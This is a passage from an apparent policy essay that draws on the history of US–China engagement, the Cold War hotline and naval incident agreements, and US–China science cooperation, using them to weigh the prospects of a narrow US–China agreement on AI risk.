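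Some of his evidence on trade only weakly supports his conclusion. He cites an index of barriers to trade in services, covering 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018. Barriers fell in eight sectors and rose in ten. The average still declined slightly because most of the increases were small, but the index does not show China steadily opening up. He also acknowledges China's weak protection of intellectual property, its theft of technology and its claims in the South China Sea that conflict with the law of the sea. China has roughly doubled its nuclear arsenal since he wrote. It broke no treaty by doing so, which shows that a state can comply with every arms control agreement it has joined and still become more threatening to its rivals.

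Finally, Johnston questions a common view among critics, that without engagement the United States would have started competing with China twenty years earlier and would be safer today. He thinks it just as plausible that the United States would have faced a poorer, angrier nuclear power that helped North Korea and Iran with their weapons programmes. Neither scenario can be checked, so his argument weakens the case that engagement failed but doesn't show that it succeeded.

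MacroPolo (2019) studied public sources from the Clinton years and concluded that engagement with China had some successes and was not an "abject failure". According to *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a review in The National Interest, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg blamed engagement's failure on Washington underestimating the Communist Party's resilience and ruthlessness. The reviewer replied that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet". Without a deadline, no evidence could count against that claim, though it may prove true.

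Much of the disagreement between Johnston and Campbell and Ratner comes from conflating the strong and weak forms of the claim. Campbell and Ratner are right about the strong form, which Johnston barely defends. Johnston has the stronger case on the weak form for China, at least up to 2019. But even the weak form failed for Russia, which tried to conquer Ukraine after decades inside the main institutions. The invasion violated sovereignty and territorial integrity, which Johnston describes as arguably the most fundamental norms in international relations.

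### How China's arms control diplomats changed

Johnston's *Social States* (2007) is the research most relevant to a narrow AI agreement. It examines a few dozen Chinese diplomats who worked in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000. Johnston concluded that increasing contact with foreign counterparts led them to accept more cooperative and more constraining arms control commitments. He called this process socialisation and divided it into mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

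Mimicking means copying others because one does not yet know how things work. When China joined the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980, it had few specialists in the subject. Ambrosetti's (2010) review of *Social States* describes how the foreign ministry built up a group of experts who learned to write working papers and argue on technical grounds, as their foreign colleagues did. As the talks became faster and more complicated, the group used its expertise to take the lead over rivals in the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. Its members' careers then depended on China staying in the negotiations. This is close to what Lindberg expected of European civil servants, although China was a one-party state.

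Social influence works through praise and embarrassment. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, while the United States had conducted a thousand or more. The treaty therefore risked making China's disadvantage permanent, and the Chinese military wanted to finish its testing programme. Chinese diplomats looked for compromises because they wanted to avoid condemnation, especially from developing countries, and to preserve China's image as a responsible power. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

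Persuasion means that officials come to believe something new. Johnston's example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a regular meeting on security in Asia and the Pacific. In Johnston's *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), a senior Chinese analyst recalls that before China joined, it did not know its interests on many regional security questions because it had never needed to research them. Johnston argued that to show persuasion, a researcher must find that officials' attitudes changed after they took part, that their behaviour changed accordingly, and that nobody had bribed or threatened them.

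That standard is hard to meet. Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews, but Olson (2012) notes in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* that they were anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001. Ambrosetti adds that Johnston struggles to rule out the simpler explanation that China joined the regional forum to counter American pressure. He also doubts that reputation and power can be separated as neatly as Johnston's argument needs, since a diplomat with a good reputation may gain influence at home. Olson points out that Johnston looked only at how the Chinese changed, not whether they changed anyone else.

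Even if Johnston is right that socialisation changed how China negotiated about weapons, it did not turn these officials into liberals or extend to how China governed. The regional forum endorsed non-interference in members' internal affairs and their right to choose their own social systems. A Chinese diplomat could accept all of the forum's norms and become more committed to non-interference, which protects one-party rule from criticism. In Johnston's own counterexamples, China would not sign the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning landmines, and criticism of its human rights record had little effect.

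### Trade policy and a safety pact

The strong form of engagement involved hundreds of millions of workers and consumers over several decades, far more than an AI risk agreement would. If exposure on that scale did not liberalise China, there is little reason to expect that a warning channel used by a few officials and engineers would. This is the clearest inference from the record, and it applies only to value convergence.

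The record is much weaker evidence about whether cooperation would spread to other subjects. Engagement was supposed to change Chinese society, which would then change the government. A safety agreement would have to work by giving officials practical problems to solve together, so the failure of engagement is not evidence that this would fail too. Trade also enriched the party and gave it reasons to tighten control, while an exchange of accident reports would do little of either. Such an exchange might still meet resistance if Beijing suspected that it had the same purpose as engagement.

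*Social States* is a better guide, but it suggests that persuasion would be difficult in talks on military AI. Johnston expected persuasion to work best in small groups that decide by consensus, especially when the subject is narrow and technical or when leaders at home do not care much about it, because officials then have room to change their minds. China's first delegates to the regional forum had some of that freedom, since the forum was not central to Beijing's diplomacy and the army was not yet fully involved. Delegates to a working group on the definition of an AI accident might have it too. Delegates negotiating over military AI would probably have very little, because Xi has dealt with the subject himself. He and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and by Bessent's account Xi agreed on a broader pledge with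 Trump in Shenzhen.

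## Why do hotlines and naval safety agreements survive without widening?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Near the end, Khrushchev had Moscow radio read out a letter to Kennedy because that was faster than sending it. The two governments set up a direct line the following year, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their navies' ships and aircraft from colliding. Both agreements outlasted the Soviet Union, but neither led to much cooperation on anything else, which makes them the clearest Cold War examples of encapsulation.

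### The Moscow–Washington hotline

American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It required each government to look after the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of an interpreter's mistake. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to an account reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with his plough. Later upgrades made the line better at its original job. In 1971 the governments agreed to add two satellite circuits. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which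 could carry maps and drawings as well as text, as Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984) explains, and in 1988 they agreed on another upgrade.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about the war that had just begun between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and Johnson used the line to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to help it. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Soviet forces stayed for nine years. The hotline could clear up a misunderstanding about aircraft,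 but it did not resolve a real disagreement about the invasion.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials thought governments should generally keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, so that other business did not make it less effective. A hotline does not create the pressure that Haas called functional spillover, because it works just as well if its users have no agreement on trade.

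Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. Less than seven weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban treaty. The timing is weak evidence of spillover, because negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 and the missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to want both agreements. A better candidate is a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, under which the American and Soviet governments would use the hotline for urgent messages. This gave the line another use, but one still related to accidental war.

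### Playing chicken at sea

The naval agreement dealt with a danger that officers faced regularly. From the mid-1960s Soviet warships followed American ones across the world's oceans. The historian David Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) that Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and manoeuvred dangerously close while the American ships were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, admitted that both sides took part in what he called a "running game of chicken".

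On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer and the USS *Walker* collided in the Sea of Japan, and another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. The damage was slight, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that American captains might be allowed to open fire. The Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, replied that it was easy to imagine what could follow if warships started shooting whenever they collided (Griffiths 2010, *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*). The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet government did not accept until November 1970.

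Winkler thinks several motives lay behind the decision. The Soviet navy had grown quickly and had put captains in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships. In 1971 a senior Soviet officer told an American delegate that the navy worried about these captains' maturity and their skill in handling ships. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown and was vulnerable to harassment. The navy also ranked low among the Soviet armed forces and would gain prestige as the only service with direct ties to its American counterpart. A government may keep a safety agreement partly for such prestige, which has nothing to do with safety.

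Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to their practical approach and to the lack of political attention. The main dispute was over the Soviet side's wish to fix how close ships and aircraft could come to one another. The Americans refused, partly because this would have made it harder to gather intelligence, and the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct. Gorshkov and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, at the summit that also produced the ABM Treaty.

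According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the rules require ships to avoid collisions and stay out of the other navy's formations. A ship may follow another to watch it, but only from a safe distance. Captains may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Ships must use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near one another, and must warn other ships when submarines are exercising nearby. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity that might endanger ships or aircraft.

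Suppose a Soviet destroyer cuts across the path of an American carrier that is landing aircraft. The carrier can signal what it is doing and ask the destroyer to keep clear. If the destroyer stays, the US Navy can protest to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and admirals from both sides can discuss the case at their next annual review. Neither navy has to call off its exercise or stop watching the other, and the agreement puts no limit on either fleet.

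The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to look for secrets and to accept that "the Russians could be right". The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, but when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting produced a protocol that slightly widened the agreement by extending its ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

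Incidents seem to have become less common, although the evidence is mainly officials' judgements rather than yearly counts. A State Department memorandum of April 1981, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* file, credits the agreement with a dramatic reduction. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente could explain some of the early fall, but not why Lehman thought naval relations were still improving in 1983, when relations between the two governments were terrible. He also said that when the Americans raised a recurring type of Soviet harassment at the reviews, it stopped, and that when the Soviet side complained about how American fighters approached its bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures.

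### Afghanistan and the Korean airliner

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter cut official exchanges and the naval talks were nearly disrupted as well. In April 1980 the Soviet navy harassed the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching its exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged eight violations in just over two weeks, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim the Americans had broken the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. He added that the United States was supposed to raise its complaints about violations at the review.

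Cifrino won the argument. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the Americans instead made the meetings less enjoyable, cutting them from ten days to five and dropping the sightseeing tours. Earlier Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport, but those who came in 1981 went to a home and garden store in Virginia. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

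The Reagan administration kept the same format for the talks. According to a National Security Council memorandum in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, Dennis Blair, who had followed the talks from the start, said the Soviet navy valued them more than the Americans did. He said the Soviets saw them as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club".

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The naval agreement did not cover Soviet air defences, but it did cover the Soviet ships that then interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything, they should "cut it out", and that they did. Another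 American admiral found the Soviets very conciliatory at the 1984 review. Both men were defending an agreement they had helped to run, but a navy that wanted to keep the status the agreement gave it had good reason to behave as they described.

The agreement has also survived serious disputes since the Soviet Union dissolved. American and Russian delegations held their annual review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). Compliance has been incomplete, however. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low passes close to the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The rules give the other side grounds for complaint but cannot stop a government that wants to send a threatening message.

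### The weaker agreement with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea. Griffiths finds it much more diplomatic in character than the Soviet agreement. The 1998 agreement gave naval officers a smaller role and included no way for ships or aircraft to communicate during an encounter.

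On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held them for eleven days. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, and Dennis Blair had succeeded him in that command, so the United States had people who understood naval talks. Griffiths argues that a better agreement would have given the pilots radio frequencies and codes, the two headquarters a way to exchange urgent messages, and both militaries a private meeting afterwards to establish the facts. He also concedes that good flying and existing procedures could have prevented the collision.

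The two governments later filled some of the gaps by agreeing on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. But in its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This suggests that a lack of rules was not the main problem.

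A working hotline did not help much either. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was studying the weather. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

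Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contacts to show displeasure. It suspended military exchanges in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. The talks resumed after Xi and Biden met in November 2023, and American officials reported fewer risky intercepts around the same time. *US-China Military Officials Meet under MMCA* (Baig, 2025) discusses a later round. All of this preceded the two governments' 2026 agreement on an AI incident channel and a military communications memorandum. The 1998 agreement has survived, but its meetings have depended on the wider relationship, so it is closer to capture by rivalry than to encapsulation.

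### Which features explain the difference?

A shared and frequent danger helps these agreements survive if both sides feel it in a similar way. American and Soviet ships met all over the world, and each side had vessels far from home that the other could harass. American and Chinese forces have mostly met near China. UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* summarises Pedrozo's (2012) argument that Moscow shared Washington's interest in free navigation, while American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. If Beijing wants American surveillance flights there to stop, it may see some advantage in the danger, and a rule that made the flights safer would mainly help the Americans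 continue them.

An agreement can therefore have equal terms but unequal benefits, and Grieco's formula for relative gains shows how this can lead a state to reject it. The formula takes a state's own payoff and subtracts the other side's advantage multiplied by *k*, the state's sensitivity to that gap. Suppose a safety rule is worth 4 to each of two navies that meet all over the world. Their payoffs are equal, so each navy values the rule at 4 however much it fears the other. Now suppose that most encounters happen off one country's coast, and the rule is worth 4 to the visiting navy but only 1 to the coastal one. If the coastal navy's *k* is 1, it values the rule at 1 − (4 − 1), or −2, and rejects it, even though both navies would have the same obligations.

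The Soviet Union also resented Western ships near its shores, but it had a large fleet abroad to protect and signed anyway, so resentment alone does not rule out an agreement. China's navy now sails much more widely than it did when Pedrozo was writing, and its interests may come to resemble the Soviet ones. The problem he raised about civilian vessels may be harder to solve. In 2009 Chinese fishing boats, apparently acting under official direction, helped harass an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, and an agreement between navies would not have applied to them.

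Griffiths puts more weight on professional counterparts. Naval officers led the American–Soviet reviews, and diplomats advised them. A State Department official who attended one after a serious incident was "utterly amazed" at how frank and objective the officers were. Griffiths also notes that the accusations against the American pilot in 2001 seem to have come from China's diplomats, and infers that military officers could have settled the facts in private. That reading is generous, since governments usually rely on diplomats to make their case in public. Professional contact probably helps, but only if political leaders let the professionals talk. Prueher's experience did not help him while nobody in Beijing had permission to answer.

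Low publicity may have helped the naval agreement survive, but it seems enough that its meetings gave politicians little to win or lose. The arms treaties overshadowed the agreement at the 1972 summit, and hardly anyone had a political stake in attacking it. Days of television coverage made quiet conversation harder after the collision and the balloon. But the naval channel still worked during the dispute over the Korean airliner, one of the most public of the Cold War, and Lehman held a news conference in 1983 to say how well the agreement was going.

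The two cases differ most in whether officials kept the talks separate from other disputes. American officials had to keep choosing to do so with the Soviets. Hayward considered linking the 1980 review to the *Harlan County*, and Pentagon officials had already considered moving or postponing it because of Afghanistan. They went ahead because they thought the United States would lose by staying away, and the Soviet navy wanted the status the talks gave it. Beijing has seen less to lose and has found cancelling meetings an easy way to protest. The United States has used the same tactic with other contacts. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon, the day before it was shot down. Two main cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed. The separation may also be partly a result of the shared danger, since governments are less likely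 to interrupt talks that protect their own sailors.

### Growth and copying

These agreements support much of what Mitrany believed. Two hostile governments isolated a practical problem, gave it to people who understood it and kept working on it through a political crisis. But their cooperation did not grow as he predicted. The navies did not form a joint body with its own powers, and there is no sign that attending the reviews made Soviet officers more liberal or less loyal to Moscow. Haas expected little spillover from defence, which is closer to what happened.

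The naval agreement did help produce some further agreements. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, claiming a right of innocent passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. Four months later the admirals discussed the incident frankly at their review, although the agreement applied only outside territorial waters. Griffiths credits the admirals' recommendations with helping to produce a joint statement in September 1989 on how to interpret the rules of passage. The agreement also inspired others on dangerous military activities, which covered all the armed forces. This fits functional spillover, which predicts that a problem one agreement cannot solve will lead to another. But Gorbachev was already improving relations more widely by then, and the new agreements still dealt with accidents and unintended clashes.

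Mitrany also expected a successful agency to become a model, and he was largely right about this. Winkler's 1996 list and one from the European Leadership Network together name thirteen other states that made similar naval agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia. Japan and South Korea signed theirs after the Cold War, partly because annual meetings offered a non-political way to get to know the Russian navy. Poland and West Germany made one in 1990, and Malaysia and Indonesia adapted the idea in 2001. This copying differs from widening because each pair of states could take up a limited agreement without cooperating on a second subject.

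Attempts to copy the original agreement were no better protected from politics than the agreement itself. Arab and Israeli naval experts agreed on a draft in the mid-1990s, but the regional peace process collapsed before political leaders could consider it. Griffiths reports that the experts' contacts still led to some discreet cooperation at sea, which continued after relations worsened. India and Pakistan promised in 1999 to negotiate an agreement, but the 2008 attack on Mumbai interrupted their talks. Governments can also copy a weak model. Ross (2015) describes a proposed maritime mechanism between Japan and China as reportedly based on the 1998 US–China agreement, and argues that it lacked the tools to prevent the behaviour that had caused incidents between them.

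## How did security rivalry narrow US–China scientific cooperation?

The American and Soviet navies kept their safety talks going because officials repeatedly chose to separate them from other disputes. Scientific cooperation between the United States and China covered far more subjects, but since 2011 American officials have cut it back several times on security grounds. The main agreement is still in force but no longer covers AI.

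### How an issue becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitization" for the process by which governments come to treat an issue as a threat and remove it from ordinary policy. It begins when someone with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that an issue endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state. The speaker then has to convince an audience, which may be a parliament, the voters or a few other officials. If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that would normally be hard to justify, such as blanket bans or secret proceedings. If it doesn't, the speaker has made only what they called a "securitizing move".

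Suppose Arden's interior minister tells parliament that Belmar's engineers are using the exchange of port warnings to learn how to close Arden's ports. If parliament believes her, she may be able to end the exchange overnight and search engineers' laptops without a warrant. Otherwise, the exchange continues as an ordinary programme that has a budget and critics.

Buzan and his colleagues wanted to explain how people come to accept something as a threat, so they set aside whether the threat was real. Their theory therefore can't be used to judge whether Belmar is planning an attack. A government may be right to securitize scientific cooperation, but Wæver thought it was usually better to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can question the evidence.

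The French political scientist Didier Bigo thought this account gave too much weight to dramatic declarations. He argued that security agencies often turn issues into security matters through routine practices, such as watch lists and background checks, that few outsiders notice or debate.

### What the 1979 agreement made possible

President Jimmy Carter and Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), Washington wanted closer ties with China to counter the Soviet Union, so security concerns helped start the cooperation they later restricted. The agreement, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, also expressed the hope, which Mitrany would have shared, that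 scientific cooperation "can strengthen friendly relations between both countries".

The agreement sets general terms, under which government agencies had about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements by 2024, on subjects from farming to nuclear safety. In the 1990s American and Chinese researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies and showed that folic acid helps prevent serious defects of the brain and spine. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, credits joint health research with preventing millions of birth defects and improving the seasonal flu vaccine. A clean energy programme that began in 2009 involved more than 1,000 participants from American universities, national laboratories and companies.

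Cooperation also spread beyond the two governments. John Holdren, President Barack Obama's science adviser, said the agreement had given laboratories and universities "a form of permission" to work together, according to Axios' *Future of 44-year-old science agreement caught in middle of U.S.-China tensions* (2023). He added that many scientists who got to know one another became senior officials and used those relationships to work on shared problems. By 2015 American researchers were writing more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country.

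This is a better example of widening than anything in the naval agreements, and Holdren's account resembles what Lindberg expected of European officials. But China was also becoming a major scientific power. In 1991 it ranked seventh in research spending among the countries that reported figures to the OECD, and by 2021 it ranked second. American scientists would probably have sought Chinese partners anyway, though perhaps fewer of them. The cooperation also didn't settle American policymakers' doubts about it. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, finds that they worried from the beginning about military uses of the research, Chinese secrecy and the treatment of American researchers in China. For decades the two governments negotiated over these problems and kept the agreement going.

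### The Wolf Amendment

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its money for bilateral work with China. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, added the ban to a spending law because he objected to Chinese spying and China's human rights record. Congress has renewed it every year, with an exception for projects that NASA certifies pose no risk of passing on sensitive technology and involve no officials responsible for human rights abuses.

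The original ban also applied to the White House science office, which manages the 1979 agreement for the United States. Holdren, who ran the office, still hosted Chinese officials that May. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the visit.

The amendment's effect on science is hard to measure. China completed its own space station in 2022, but it had never been a partner in the International Space Station and might have built its own even without the amendment. The exception has occasionally allowed cooperation. In late 2023 NASA used it to let NASA-funded researchers apply for lunar samples from China's Chang'e 5 mission, and in April 2025 China announced loans of samples to Brown University and Stony Brook University.

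### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Attorney General Jeff Sessions described Chinese spying as a threat to American prosperity and security, and prosecutors began to examine university researchers as well as suspected spies. In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* finding 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of all defendants.

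Many of the academics faced charges over what they had told their funders. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, spent a year under indictment for allegedly hiding ties to China in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 after Department of Energy officials said he had not been required to disclose those ties. Universities had usually handled such disputes themselves, so criminal charges were the kind of exceptional measure that securitization theory predicts. But some of the cases were sound. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

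The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Newsday attributes the decision to several failed prosecutions and concern about racial profiling. Ending it was a partial return to ordinary policy, in Wæver's sense, but many scientists had already changed their plans.

Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), used the addresses on published papers to track where scientists of Chinese descent worked. About 900 left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a sharp rise after 2018. The share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%, so the number moving there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760. The China Initiative explains only part of this increase, because Chinese universities were also offering better jobs by then and there were more scientists of Chinese descent who could leave. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 of these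 scientists at American universities. Of those who replied, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. Scientists who were afraid may have been more likely to reply, although fear may also have stopped some from replying.

Joint publications fell as well. In Elsevier's Scopus database, papers with authors in both countries dropped about 7%, from nearly 63,000 a year early in the decade to about 58,500 in 2022. An analysis for *Nature* in 2022 found that the number of authors who listed posts in both countries had fallen by more than 20% in three years. China closed its borders for much of this period because of the pandemic, but Seligsohn and Kennedy point out that Chinese researchers' work with the European Union continued to grow, which suggests that American policy was partly responsible for the decline.

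The clearest causal evidence comes from a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. From 2018, it asked universities to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared American scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, and the difference was clearer in citations to their papers than in the number they published. The pandemic disrupted both groups' foreign work, so it is less likely to explain the gap.

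### The fight over renewal

The 1979 agreement normally ran for five-year terms, the latest of which was due to end on 27 August 2023. That June, the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik and other lawmakers urged the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, not to renew it. According to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*, their letter objected to a joint farming project that used drone images to manage irrigation, because armed forces could use the same techniques. It also mentioned a 2018 project in which the two countries' weather agencies launched balloons together, a sensitive subject because the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon four months before the letter.

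The State Department asked for a six-month extension to "amend and strengthen the terms", according to Axios' *U.S. seeks short-term extension to science and tech agreement with China* (2023). It agreed to another six-month extension in February 2024. Negotiators had no deal when that expired, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August. Members of Congress meanwhile proposed bills to make the department give 30 days' notice before it signed or renewed any science agreement with China. The two governments signed a protocol in Beijing on 13 December 2024, five weeks before President Joe Biden left office. It renewed the agreement for five years from the day it had lapsed.

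### What the protocol excluded and added

The protocol applies only to work between the two governments. Seligsohn and Kennedy explain that earlier versions also covered universities and students, and people understood them to encourage cooperation in all academic fields. The new text covers only the natural sciences. According to the State Department, it includes basic research in fields such as weather, oceanography and geology, and supports work on tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality and farm pests.

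The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes the department's main exclusion: "This Agreement does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies." The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* reports that these include technologies related to AI and quantum computing, so even AI safety research would probably need a different agreement.

Several of the new safeguards protect researchers. Each government promises its best efforts to let the other's scientists and equipment enter and leave quickly, and to give the scientists access to relevant places, institutions and data. Under the text, neither government should arbitrarily detain or threaten participants, or stop them from leaving the country. Seligsohn and Kennedy call this wording blunt, but "should" and "best efforts" commit a government to less than "shall" would.

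A new annex on data calls for openness and equal treatment, and sets out how agencies can voluntarily exchange government data. Either side can start a dispute procedure if the other breaks the terms, and can cancel a project if the other acts in bad faith. The US State Department examines each proposal before a wider review led by the White House.

In China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), the lawyer Mark Cohen argues that the negotiators left important problems unsolved. They did not require the two sides to share information on patents from joint work. The English text makes projects subject to each country's "regulations", but the Chinese text uses a word for a lower-level rule. Cohen worries that this would let Chinese officials reintroduce unfair rules on who owns inventions without changing any law. He still prefers what he calls "a narrow and weak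 bridge" to no agreement.

### What has happened since

The State Department published the text of the agreement in April 2025. The same month, press reports suggested that the department would close the office that handled such agreements. Seligsohn and Kennedy found that cooperation between the two governments remained "highly constrained". In May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) published a favourable account of scientific exchange with the United States. It described school seminars, student visits and unofficial discussions of AI safety, but named no new research project under the agreement.

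In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, decided to replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) reports that the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions.

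Later that month the Pentagon updated its own list of foreign institutions whose activities it considers a risk to American research. The list now names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. Scientists with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with the listed institutions or use their equipment. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) notes that the list had long included military academies and universities close to the arms industry, but now also includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities. The Pentagon did not give its evidence against individual institutions. These lists fit Bigo's account well, since officials can add a university without having to persuade the public that it is dangerous.

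The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule. It would in effect extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal agency and every federally funded scientist, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The proposal drew almost half a million public comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the *Post* analysed were negative. A bipartisan temporary funding bill delayed the rule from October to December 2026. So a large part of the audience has not accepted that the danger justifies the measure.

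China's commerce ministry objected to the Pentagon's list, accusing Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security", according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The same complaint applies to Beijing, whose own data security law has made it harder for foreign scientists to work in China.

### Overreaction or correction?

Critics of the agreement have good evidence that China was getting more from it than it gave. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to joint projects. China had commercialised these patents with no commercial benefit to the United States. China has also reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the United States had helped to fund. The difference in student numbers is weaker evidence.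 In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States and a reported 469 Americans were studying in China, but American universities chose the Chinese students and benefited from their work.

But the exchange was still useful to Americans. According to FAS's *US-China Scientific Cooperation “Mutually Beneficial”*, the State Department reported to Congress that joint projects in the period before the restrictions tightened had sped up American research and brought "significant direct benefit" to American agencies. The department ran the agreement, so it was judging its own work, but the benefits to medicine are well documented.

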